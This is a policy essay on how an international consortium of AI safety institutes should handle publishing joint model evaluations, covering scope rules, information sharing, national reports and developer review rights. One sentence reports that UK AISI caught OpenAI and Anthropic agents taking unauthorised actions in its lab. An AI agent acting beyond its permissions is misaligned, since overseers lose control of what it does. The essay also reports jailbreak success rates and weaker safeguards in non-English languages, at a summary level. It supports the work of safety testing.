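# How an international consortium of AI safety institutes should decide when and what to publish

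## The institutes, the science collaborations and the decision to be made

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They measure what a model can do and probe the safeguards its developer has put around it. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023, and other governments soon followed. "Safety institute" is the common label, but official names vary. The British body now calls itself the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the European Union the AI Office does this work.

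Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has released for download. To test other models, an institute needs the developer's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers decide who receives access and in what form. Some institutes have access. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the American centre says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

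An institute in that position may be among the first to learn that a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. Deciding whom to tell, and how soon, is hard for one government. It is harder for a consortium, a group of institutes from several countries that tests together and publishes jointly, because the members have to agree and none of them commands the others. Large physics collaborations have used shared written rules to reach agreement for decades, but safety institutes have no settled public rule of this kind.

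### The Network

The existing consortium is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State, with the American institute as its first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten are members today.

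The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding *Mission statement* (2024) touches only briefly on publication. It sets four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion), each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members plan to share the most relevant research results and may share results from their domestic evaluations, in both cases as appropriate. Ten governments had to accept the text, so it probably could not have been much more specific. But it names nobody to judge what is appropriate and gives no test for judging it. At the launch the members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, two of which, transparency and reproducibility, favour full disclosure.

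In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, where they dropped "safety" from the group's name and changed its emphasis. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents the new name as reflecting a turn towards the science of measurement, and announces that the United Kingdom would become Network Coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests. Government agencies can be expected to pursue their governments' aims, so a publication rule for the Network has to work among members who may want different things from the same finding.

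### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues looked for a later one, up to October 2026, and found none.

The first was a pilot in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that at least two benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. This mattered little because the members wanted to find out what happens when three institutes run the same test.

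On the mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answer and to the limit on the length of its output. After these were corrected, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The reading test produced a wider spread, with 73.3% for the United Kingdom, 77.5% for Singapore and 82.7% for the United States. This gap came from differences in method rather than a bug, because the American team had the model reason step by step and had spent more time tuning their instructions. Had each institute published alone, readers would have seen three governments report scores for the same model that differed by as much as nine points, and could not have told whether a software fault or a defensible choice of method was the cause.

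The results of the second exercise came out in February 2025. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as lead authors. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the multilingual part in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. For that part, the Singapore institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. Members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). A third model graded the answers and human annotators checked the grades. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, with a gap of up to roughly 10 to 15%, and protection against jailbreaking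 was weakest. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. The United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The two models' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with highs of about 99% in the earlier conversational tests, although the models and topics differed and the samples were small. The two automated graders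 disagreed with human annotators on 23% and 28% of cases. In the cybersecurity strand, two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

Those scores are poor, but the members presented them as indicative and emphasized method. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus", and Vij and colleagues say much the same of the second exercise. The published lessons are about token limits, translation, grading instructions and annotation guides. The public accounts give no sign that the members tested an unreleased model, and the test material came largely from public benchmarks. As far as the public record shows, the Network has therefore never had to decide what to do with a joint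 finding that could help an attacker.

The Network has nonetheless been making publication decisions. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the second exercise but do not say which results belong to which model. Seah and colleagues leave the models unnamed, giving only their relative size and whether their weights are open. This may have been to keep readers from treating a study of method as a ranking, which would fit with what *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says about ranking models not being the main focus. The timing seems even less likely to have followed a rule. The pilot was published with the San Francisco meeting and the second exercise on the opening day of the Paris AI summit. The third accompanied a Network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the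 third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Scheduling publication around diplomatic events is harmless for a paper on grading instructions, but it would be a bad way to schedule a warning.

The members also did very different work under one shared name. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code each institute's role in each exercise, producing 29 records. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. The reports don't document Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, though Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third and both countries translated and annotated. The coding depends on what the reports mention, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. But a member that has only seen outputs from another institute's computers is poorly placed to vouch for the result. Public accounts also differ on who led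 the third exercise, with Seah and colleagues naming Singapore and the United Kingdom and the Australian page adding Japan.

### The missing rule

In February 2026 the Network set out where its members agreed and where they did not. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight points of agreement, several of them about reporting: evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainties, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. One open question is "What information should be shared, and what should not?" The members see a tension here, because openness about methods can help someone else reproduce a worrying capability. They add that this probably matters less when the capability measured is of no concern, as with public benchmarks. Most of what the Network has published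 so far falls into this category.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a careful manual for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It explains how to choose a benchmark, tune a model's performance without contaminating the final score, keep logs and find bugs. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as safeguard testing, agent evaluations and studies of whether a model makes a person more able to do harm. An alarming finding would most likely come from those areas. The closest it comes to a publication rule is the glossary entry on preregistration, the practice of fixing the research plan before collecting data. The entry recommends that evaluators review and approve the experiments,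 and even draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model. This would settle the form of a report in advance, but not who may see it or when.

Individual members have begun to address publication themselves. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the Seoul document, links to an essay in which the Canadian institute argues for openness with selective withholding. The Network has not adopted this view as policy. The announcement promises further best practices, with particular attention to agents, but mentions none on publication. As of early December 2026, no later Network document appears to set best practices for publication.

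### Two collaborations that publish as one

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana. They register gravitational waves, minute distortions of space that reach Earth from events such as the collision of two black holes. More than 1,600 scientists work on its data through the LIGO Scientific Collaboration. They publish their main observational results with two partner groups, Virgo, which runs a detector near Pisa and has nearly 900 members, and KAGRA, which runs one underground in Japan and has more than 400. The groups publish together mostly because they need each other's measurements. A passing lorry or an instrument fault can imitate a signal in one detector, so confidence in a detection comes largely from seeing the same pattern at distant sites. Small differences in arrival time also show where in the sky the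 source lies. A group that published on its own would still rely on the others' data. In 2007, eight years before the first detection, LIGO and Virgo agreed to pool their data and publish jointly.

ATLAS is one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. The collaboration has about 6,000 members from some 40 countries, and roughly 3,000 of them sign its papers as authors, in alphabetical order. They all sign because the results depend on a shared instrument. The handful of physicists who do the final analysis for a measurement of the Higgs boson rely on the people who built the detector, calibrated it, chose which collisions to record and wrote the reconstruction software. This arrangement has a drawback, because an error in shared software can affect every result. The collider therefore has a second experiment,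 CMS, with its own detector and collaboration. Both experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012, using separate data.

Like LIGO, a consortium of safety institutes gains confidence in its results by comparing sites, which is how the pilot exercise caught the fault in the mathematics scores. Like ATLAS, it has many contributors who stand behind a result that few of them could produce alone. The CMS arrangement is also a reason for caution, because if every institute joins one analysis on one platform, no separate team is left to notice a mistake in it.

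The differences are at least as important for anyone thinking of borrowing the physicists' rules.

| | LIGO, Virgo, KAGRA and ATLAS | Safety institutes testing together |
|---|---|---|
| What a hostile reader gains from full detail | Almost nothing | Sometimes a working method of attack |
| Who the members are | Universities and research laboratories | Government bodies with national aims |
| Who owns the object studied | Nobody | A company, which can restrict access or change the model |

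The first row applies only to some findings. A joint report on how translation affects scores gives nobody the means to cause harm, and the physics rules could apply to such work with little change. A dangerous-capability finding, meaning evidence that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, needs protections that no physics collaboration has had reason to design. People in biosecurity and computer security have more experience with such protections.

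The contrast in the second row is real but easy to overstate. Governments fund the physics too, and CERN is a treaty organisation. But no minister has to approve a paper on the Higgs boson, and a member state would struggle to name a national interest in delaying one. Staff at a safety institute may work a few doors from officials who negotiate with the developer, buy its products or use its models for defence.

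The third row affects how results can be checked. ATLAS can return to its stored collisions for years, but a developer can replace a model within weeks, after which another institute may be unable to repeat the test. The consortium may also need the same developer's goodwill for access to the next model, so an institute that publishes something unwelcome could jeopardise that access, a risk that physicists do not face.

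### Four questions in one

A consortium must decide whether to publish a finding, when to publish it, what to include, and who should receive it. People tend to argue about these four decisions as if they were a single choice between releasing the finding and withholding it. Suppose a consortium finds, in a test before release, that a model can break into a company's network without human help. The members may agree at once that the public should eventually know, but disagree about whether to wait until the developer has repaired the safeguards. They may also disagree about what to include. One member may wish to print the instructions that got the model to do it, so that others can verify the claim, while another would describe them only in general terms. And the developer, the ten governments, the operators of vulnerable networks and the general public need not all receive the same account.

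The answers constrain one another. A short report without technical detail can go out sooner and to more people than a full one, and a warning to network operators can be effective well before any public paper exists. Making the decisions separately also limits what a reluctant member can ask for. A government that objects to one paragraph has grounds to dispute that paragraph, but not to hold back the finding. A developer that needs three weeks for a repair can justify a delay of three weeks, but no longer.

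## Deciding which results belong to the consortium and which to a single member

A consortium decides whether, when, what and to whom to publish only for findings that belong to it. A scope rule determines which findings those are. If the rule is too narrow, a member that dislikes the joint process can repeat the test at home and publish the result as national work. If it is too broad, an institute needs the agreement of nine other governments to report on a model that anyone can download. Some governments have ordered their institutes to publish, and those institutes would probably ignore such a broad rule or stay out of joint tests to avoid it.

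### LIGO's triggers for review

LIGO has the same difficulty because its member groups also do their own research. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's publication policy (2018) covers any work that has at least one of four features. The head of the member group must send such work to a publications committee before posting it anywhere.

The clearest trigger for review is the use of data from one of the collaboration's instruments. The stated reason is that a reader who sees a graph of a detector's performance may reasonably assume that the author speaks for the collaboration. This reason has little to do with who owns the data. The committee may waive review if the data are already in the open literature and no other trigger applies.

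Work also needs review if discussions inside the collaboration significantly influenced it. This protects people who share unfinished ideas in closed meetings. The same applies if the group had promised the work in its memorandum of understanding, the agreement under which each institution joins, or if it used the collaboration's software or hardware to analyse instrument data, design a future instrument or otherwise directly serve the collaboration's mission.

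The last trigger covers statements that can reflect on the collaboration, such as a review article about LIGO's performance. It is much weaker than the others because the committee's chair decides whether the paper needs review, and if the paper has a short author list, its authors need not accept the suggestions they receive.

Independent work by a single group is exempt if it is outside the collaborative programme, not significantly influenced by the collaboration, "or" not identified in a memorandum. Read literally, the "or" would exempt a paper shaped by a collaboration meeting merely because no memorandum mentions it. The influence trigger contradicts this reading. Physicists on good terms can tolerate the drafting error, but government lawyers might not, so a consortium should write "and".

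### Triggers for joint AI tests

All four triggers have workable equivalents, but each needs a limit that LIGO did not have to spell out.

| LIGO trigger | Equivalent for joint AI testing | What stays with the single member |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument data | Outputs, logs, scores and annotations from a joint test, or from access a developer gave to the group | Its own test of a publicly available model; reuse of published joint results |
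| Influence of the collaboration | A study that depends on non-public information from another member | A study it had registered before it received that information |
| Shared software or hardware | Another member's private test questions, unreleased tools or secure computers | Work with open-source tools and public benchmarks |
| Statements that reflect on the group | Passages that discuss a joint result or another member's result | The rest of the report, and the final wording of those passages |

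The software row shows how a scope rule can easily become too broad. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from UK AISI, is used well beyond Britain. The American centre used it to run its agent tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). If using a common tool were enough to bring a result under the rule, that evaluation would have needed British review. Private test questions are different, because a careless publication can spoil them for everyone.

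The influence row prevents a member from repeating a joint test at home and claiming the result as its own. Suppose a joint exercise finds that an open-weight model can write working attack code. Any member could download the model the next day, run the same tasks and announce the result alone. But another member may have been planning that test for months, and it would be unfair to treat its work as joint because a colleague mentioned a similar result on a call. The bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2015) contain a partial remedy. Members tell the spokesperson what they plan to analyse, and a committee keeps a list of all current analyses that every member can see. A dated list of planned national tests would let an institute show that its idea came first. Entries could be brief, since the name of an unreleased model may be confidential.

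The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a neuroscience collaboration, draws the line differently. Its policy covers any work that uses its data before public release, and later work that uses the data if a member is among the authors. The second rule would be too broad for safety institutes, because it would bring a national paper back under joint control years after the joint results came out, when LIGO's waiver would exempt it.

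LIGO's policy also applies to talks and press releases. A consortium's policy needs to cover them too, since a minister's statement may reach far more people than the technical report behind it. LIGO trusts the head of each group to notice when a trigger applies. An institute's director may be under pressure from a minister to decide that no trigger applies, so the director should at least record the decision and the reason for it in writing.

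### What members show one another

The triggers apply when a member wants to publish. They don't specify what a member must show the others beforehand, so an institute can keep a result out of the joint process by not sharing it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, proposes a way to decide what to share, from the standpoint of the UK and US institutes, which have the closest access to leading developers.

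The framework sorts information that would be useful to share by two questions about risk. Does it include sensitive or proprietary material? Could a leak advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security? If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust", and they should keep it from the Network for now but might share it with a particular ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it is in a "Gray Area", and the institutes decide case by case according to domestic priorities.

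Thurnherr's "No Brainers" include evaluation standards, testing infrastructure, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. The "Gray Area" includes early research, risk forecasts and detailed test methods. The "High Trust" category includes model weights, access to unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

Test results can change category when a model is released. Before release, results from a pre-deployment test are "High Trust" because a leak could reveal to competitors what the developer is about to sell, and could help rival states catch up. The developer might then refuse access next time. Release lowers these risks, since outsiders can now test the product themselves, and the results move to the "Gray Area". They don't move to a less restricted category because an institute can still damage relations with the developer by sharing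 detailed results without its agreement. Techniques for drawing out a dangerous capability can also help an attacker long after release.

Institutes already seem to work much this way. The Network's joint tests have mostly used public material, whereas the American and British institutes tested an unreleased model together in late 2024, according to a NIST news list.

LIGO's bylaws adopt nearly the opposite principle, giving all members "free and equal access" to the collaboration's data so long as they follow its rules on use and publication. The case for equal access is that a member that has not seen the evidence cannot honestly put its name to the conclusion, and that its hospitals and banks may be as exposed to a new attack as anyone's. Under Thurnherr's defaults, eight of the Network's ten members might learn about a dangerous model only when it went on sale. Thurnherr accepts that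 openness builds trust among members, but the two questions measure only the harm of a leak, not the harm of leaving a member uninformed.

Even so, giving every member equal access to everything would be a mistake. LIGO can do so because its data are harmless if they leak, but leaked attack methods could do harm, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Developers would also have good reason to withdraw if the results of a confidential test in London were automatically sent to institutes in ten capitals.

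A narrower principle, that every institute signing a finding has equal access to the evidence for it, would keep most of what matters. If only two institutes may see the evidence, only those two should publish. The others can receive the conclusion, then the full file after release unless someone gives a reason to withhold it. Members can also apply the two questions to each part of a file separately, since a headline score and the instructions that produced it carry very different risks. Thurnherr likewise calls for finer categories in later work.

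Open-weight models complicate the dividing line at release because they can have two release dates, one for the model and one for its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so other members most need the result before the weights are published. A framework that used only the first date would count that period as after release.

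### When a member publishes alone

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models on its own account. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, cites the plan and compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

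CAISI went on to assess Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, followed in 2026 by DeepSeek V4 Pro and by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also assessed Kimi K3 with the British institute. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The latest evaluation on NIST's list in early December 2026 was of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI published it on 17 September, about five weeks after the model's release, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

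Speed is one reason to leave members this freedom. Another is that withholding results would achieve little when the model is public, since others can test it too. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published their own tests of GLM-5.3 twelve days after the American centre did. They reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. A consortium that held back its members' findings would have left companies to report on the model.

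Separate national tests also catch mistakes, as Japan's work on the same model shows. The Japanese institute set GLM-5.3 to write attack code for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its first average score was 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 of the older GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found in the logs that the model had never called the tool that graded its code on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mainly ones that controlled how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score then rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

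The American figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan allowed one. Because both methods are public, readers can see that the two results roughly agree, which they could not have learned from a single joint number.

Letting members publish independently can also confuse readers. On 2 October, two weeks after the American assessment of GLM-5.3, the Japanese institute published a note on GLM-5.2 saying that advanced attack-writing ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It updated that finding on 30 October. Neither institute was wrong about the model it had tested, but for four weeks a reader could have drawn opposite conclusions from two members of the same Network. The institutes might have prevented this by giving each other advance notice, without either having a veto.

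The more serious worry is that national rivalry determines which results the public sees. The American centre, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a stated role that includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards. All four assessments of named models on its 2026 news list concern Chinese models. It has also tested many American models, some before release, but has not published most of the results. The published record is lopsided, partly because American developers share unreleased models in confidence.

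The measurements look sounder than the rhetoric around them. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's own figures, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It had also fixed its benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from picking them after seeing the results, though not from starting with a set that favoured one side. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and likened its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. That is decent evidence that CAISI did not invent weaknesses,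 though the two institutes work closely together.

So rivalry shows mostly in the choice of models and in the wording. The pattern is partly reversed in China, where a state research institute has tested domestic models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute, CAICT, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025 and rated two of them high-risk. Most of the reported results are anonymous. If governments identify foreign models that fail but are vague about failures in their own countries' models, readers will know least about the models they are most likely to use.

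Members would not let a consortium take over national publication to solve this problem, but it can keep its name off national reports. LIGO already bars members who give a talk for a small group of authors from using its logo or speaking on its behalf, and it requires a disclaimer in any thesis it has not reviewed. A national report on AI could carry a similar disclaimer saying that other members did not review it. The report should also give the test settings, including the number of attempts, so that another institute can compare results. When two institutes do the work, as with Kimi K3, the report belongs to those two.

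### What the law lets members promise

A file that one institute sends to another comes under the recipient's law, whatever confidentiality terms the sender puts in the covering letter. If Singapore's institute sends the logs of a worrying test to four partners, for example, each partner's copy comes under that partner's law.

UK AISI is part of a government department, so anyone may request documents from it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 41 exempts information received in confidence if disclosure would be a breach someone could sue over. Other exemptions cover national security, confidential information from another state, commercial interests and research still being prepared for publication. For these, officials may refuse a request only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and the Information Commissioner can overrule them.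 UK AISI can therefore promise to argue for secrecy but cannot guarantee it.

An unclassified file is probably most exposed to disclosure in the United States. Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects classified material, but CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, which suits a developer's documents better than a foreign government's test logs. Exemption 5 protects discussion within and between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), however, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to communications from outsiders pursuing their own interests, so a foreign institute's comments on a draft might not qualify. A separate statute lets the Defense Department and a few other bodies withhold sensitive information supplied by foreign governments, but it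 does not cover the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits.

Canada gives Singapore's file the strongest protection. Section 13 of the Access to Information Act requires officials to refuse requests for information that a foreign government provided in confidence, unless that government consents to its release or has published it. Section 20 also requires officials to withhold a company's confidential commercial information, though they may release some of it where public health or safety clearly matters more. Canada's own findings are less protected because many of the exemptions that apply to them let officials choose whether to withhold information.

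Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and others who apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. It protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security, among other things, but allows the warnings and exchanges of information that the Act provides for. The Commission may pass confidential information to "regulatory authorities" outside the Union if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI and UK AISI are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether they qualify. Article 78 also may not cover Singapore's logs, because the AI Office would receive them through voluntary cooperation. Their confidentiality would then depend more on a separate regulation on public access to EU documents, which requires refusal where disclosure would undermine public security or international relations.

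Several of these rules are hard to apply to jointly written drafts because they protect information that one party has *obtained* from another. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a British tribunal held that a contract between two parties was not information that one had obtained from the other. By the same reasoning, a report that ten institutes wrote together may have less protection than the files that went into it. Members should therefore keep each contribution as a separate file, marked with its origin and the terms on which they received it.

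Members can promise one another only a procedure. An institute that receives a request can tell the originating member at once, consult it before answering and claim every exemption that applies. Members can also read the most dangerous material on the originating institute's computers without taking a copy. They then hold less material that a request could cover, although their notes could still be disclosed.

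Promises of openness also have limits. Canada cannot release Singapore's logs on request without Singapore's consent, and the AI Office cannot publish a developer's trade secrets even if nine partners want it to. A consortium that intends to publish should get these consents before testing starts, when it can still change the plan if someone refuses. The developer's consent is the most important one if the model is unreleased.

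## Agreeing what developers may review, delay and delete

Access to an unreleased model is usually voluntary, and a developer that consents to a test usually attaches conditions. It can ask to read the draft report, delay it or delete passages, and it can decline to lend the next model. Physics offers little guidance on these conditions because the ATLAS collaboration doesn't borrow the particle collisions it studies from anyone.

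The developer therefore has influence even if it never makes a threat. A director who wants access to the developer's next model may soften a paragraph, and nobody outside the institute would know. Although written terms cannot remove that temptation, they can settle in advance what the developer may ask for and what readers will be told about its requests.

### The models that Britain did not receive

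On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models, including a preview of the first Mythos in April, but did not get this one before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times's report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive it.

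Anthropic did not explain the decision, but its launch announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure US systems before partners received the models, adding that "they're American companies".

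*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to the 22 September launches of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed what it had done. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, but it is unclear whether OpenAI held anything back.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI as a punishment. In August the institute had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab, and it published a blog post about the behaviour of Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the post but does not link it to the decision. Some evidence suggests that the decision was not a punishment. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved too, yet OpenAI let the institute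 test GPT-6 Astra before its release shortly afterwards. Anthropic had also not stopped giving outside testers early access to its models. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates advanced models, had access to Opus 5.5 before release, and METR's *Updates* page lists a summary of that evaluation dated 22 September, the day the model launched.

The American government's wishes are the more likely explanation. For Mythos 5.1 this is an inference, because Politico's report came three weeks after the launch. The test of GPT-6 Astra is also hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new frontier model, unless American testers had finished with it first.

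On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give Britain early access without offending the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but they were not obliged to. This is a problem for anyone drafting an agreement between an institute and a developer, because the developer's government is not a party to it and can still interrupt access for reasons unrelated to anything the institute has written.

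### The American preview

Meanwhile, a US executive order from early June provides for developers to show "covered models" to the US government before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that participation is voluntary and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. On 4 August officials reviewed a framework for these previews with the companies but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute reported that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would know the details.

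Previews had begun before then. Fortune (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

A developer that has had to suspend access to its models on government orders is unlikely to treat a request from Washington as optional, even if it is called voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that companies' lists of early-access partners now need government approval, although a White House official told CNBC that the government does not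 approve releases.

One member's government may influence whether the other members of a consortium can test at all, and it may also want a say in what they publish. If an official asks a developer to get a paragraph removed and the developer tells the consortium that the paragraph contains a trade secret, the other members will be negotiating with the wrong party. An agreement should therefore require the developer to say whether any government asked for a deletion, or at least to say that it cannot answer.

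In the European Union, by contrast, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory, and said of the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". The European powers partly meet his objection. But RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and the other nine members of the Network cannot use its powers. Most joint tests of unreleased models will therefore still depend on developers' goodwill.

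### What each right does to a report

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both agreements continue under updated memoranda, alongside newer arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether these companies may comment on a report, delete parts of it or block its publication. Publishing only the review terms would do the companies little harm and would help readers judge later reports.

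A right to check facts is the easiest to grant. Developers know things about their models that testers can get wrong. The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 was far too low because of its test settings, and someone at Z.ai could probably have spotted the problem in a draft. As long as the institute has the final word, readers lose little. But a developer has no motive to point out errors that favour it. If a software fault makes a model look less able to attack a network than it is, the company may not mention it. Over many reports, the errors that survive would mostly make models look safer than they are. An institute can limit this by asking the developer to confirm the test settings before either side has seen a result.

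Developers also have good reason to ask for security redactions, which remove details that would help an attacker. They may be the only people who know whether a prompt that got past the safeguards still works. But a redaction may also spare the company embarrassment, so the institute should decide whether to make it, using its own security staff. Readers don't need the prompt if the institute still reports how often the safeguards failed.

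Trade-secret redactions are harder to check. An institute can judge whether a prompt is dangerous, but it knows less about what a rival could learn from a training method or an internal productivity figure, so it will often have to take the developer's word. These redactions also tend to remove the evidence for a conclusion, so readers learn what the testers think but cannot verify it.

A right to delay does little damage if the delay is short and has a fixed end. A developer may reasonably want a report held until the model is released. But companies also use models internally, sometimes for months, and may never release some of them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk. If the agreement ties publication only to the model's release, the report on a model kept for internal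 use will never appear. The agreement also needs a final publication date, separate from any time the developer gets to repair a flaw.

If developers could veto conclusions, readers could not trust even the favourable reports, because they could not tell whether a model had passed its tests or the developer had blocked a bad result. An institute that refuses a veto may lose access to some models, but that is better than accepting one. It can tell the public that it did not test a model, whereas under a veto it might have to keep quiet about a danger it had found.

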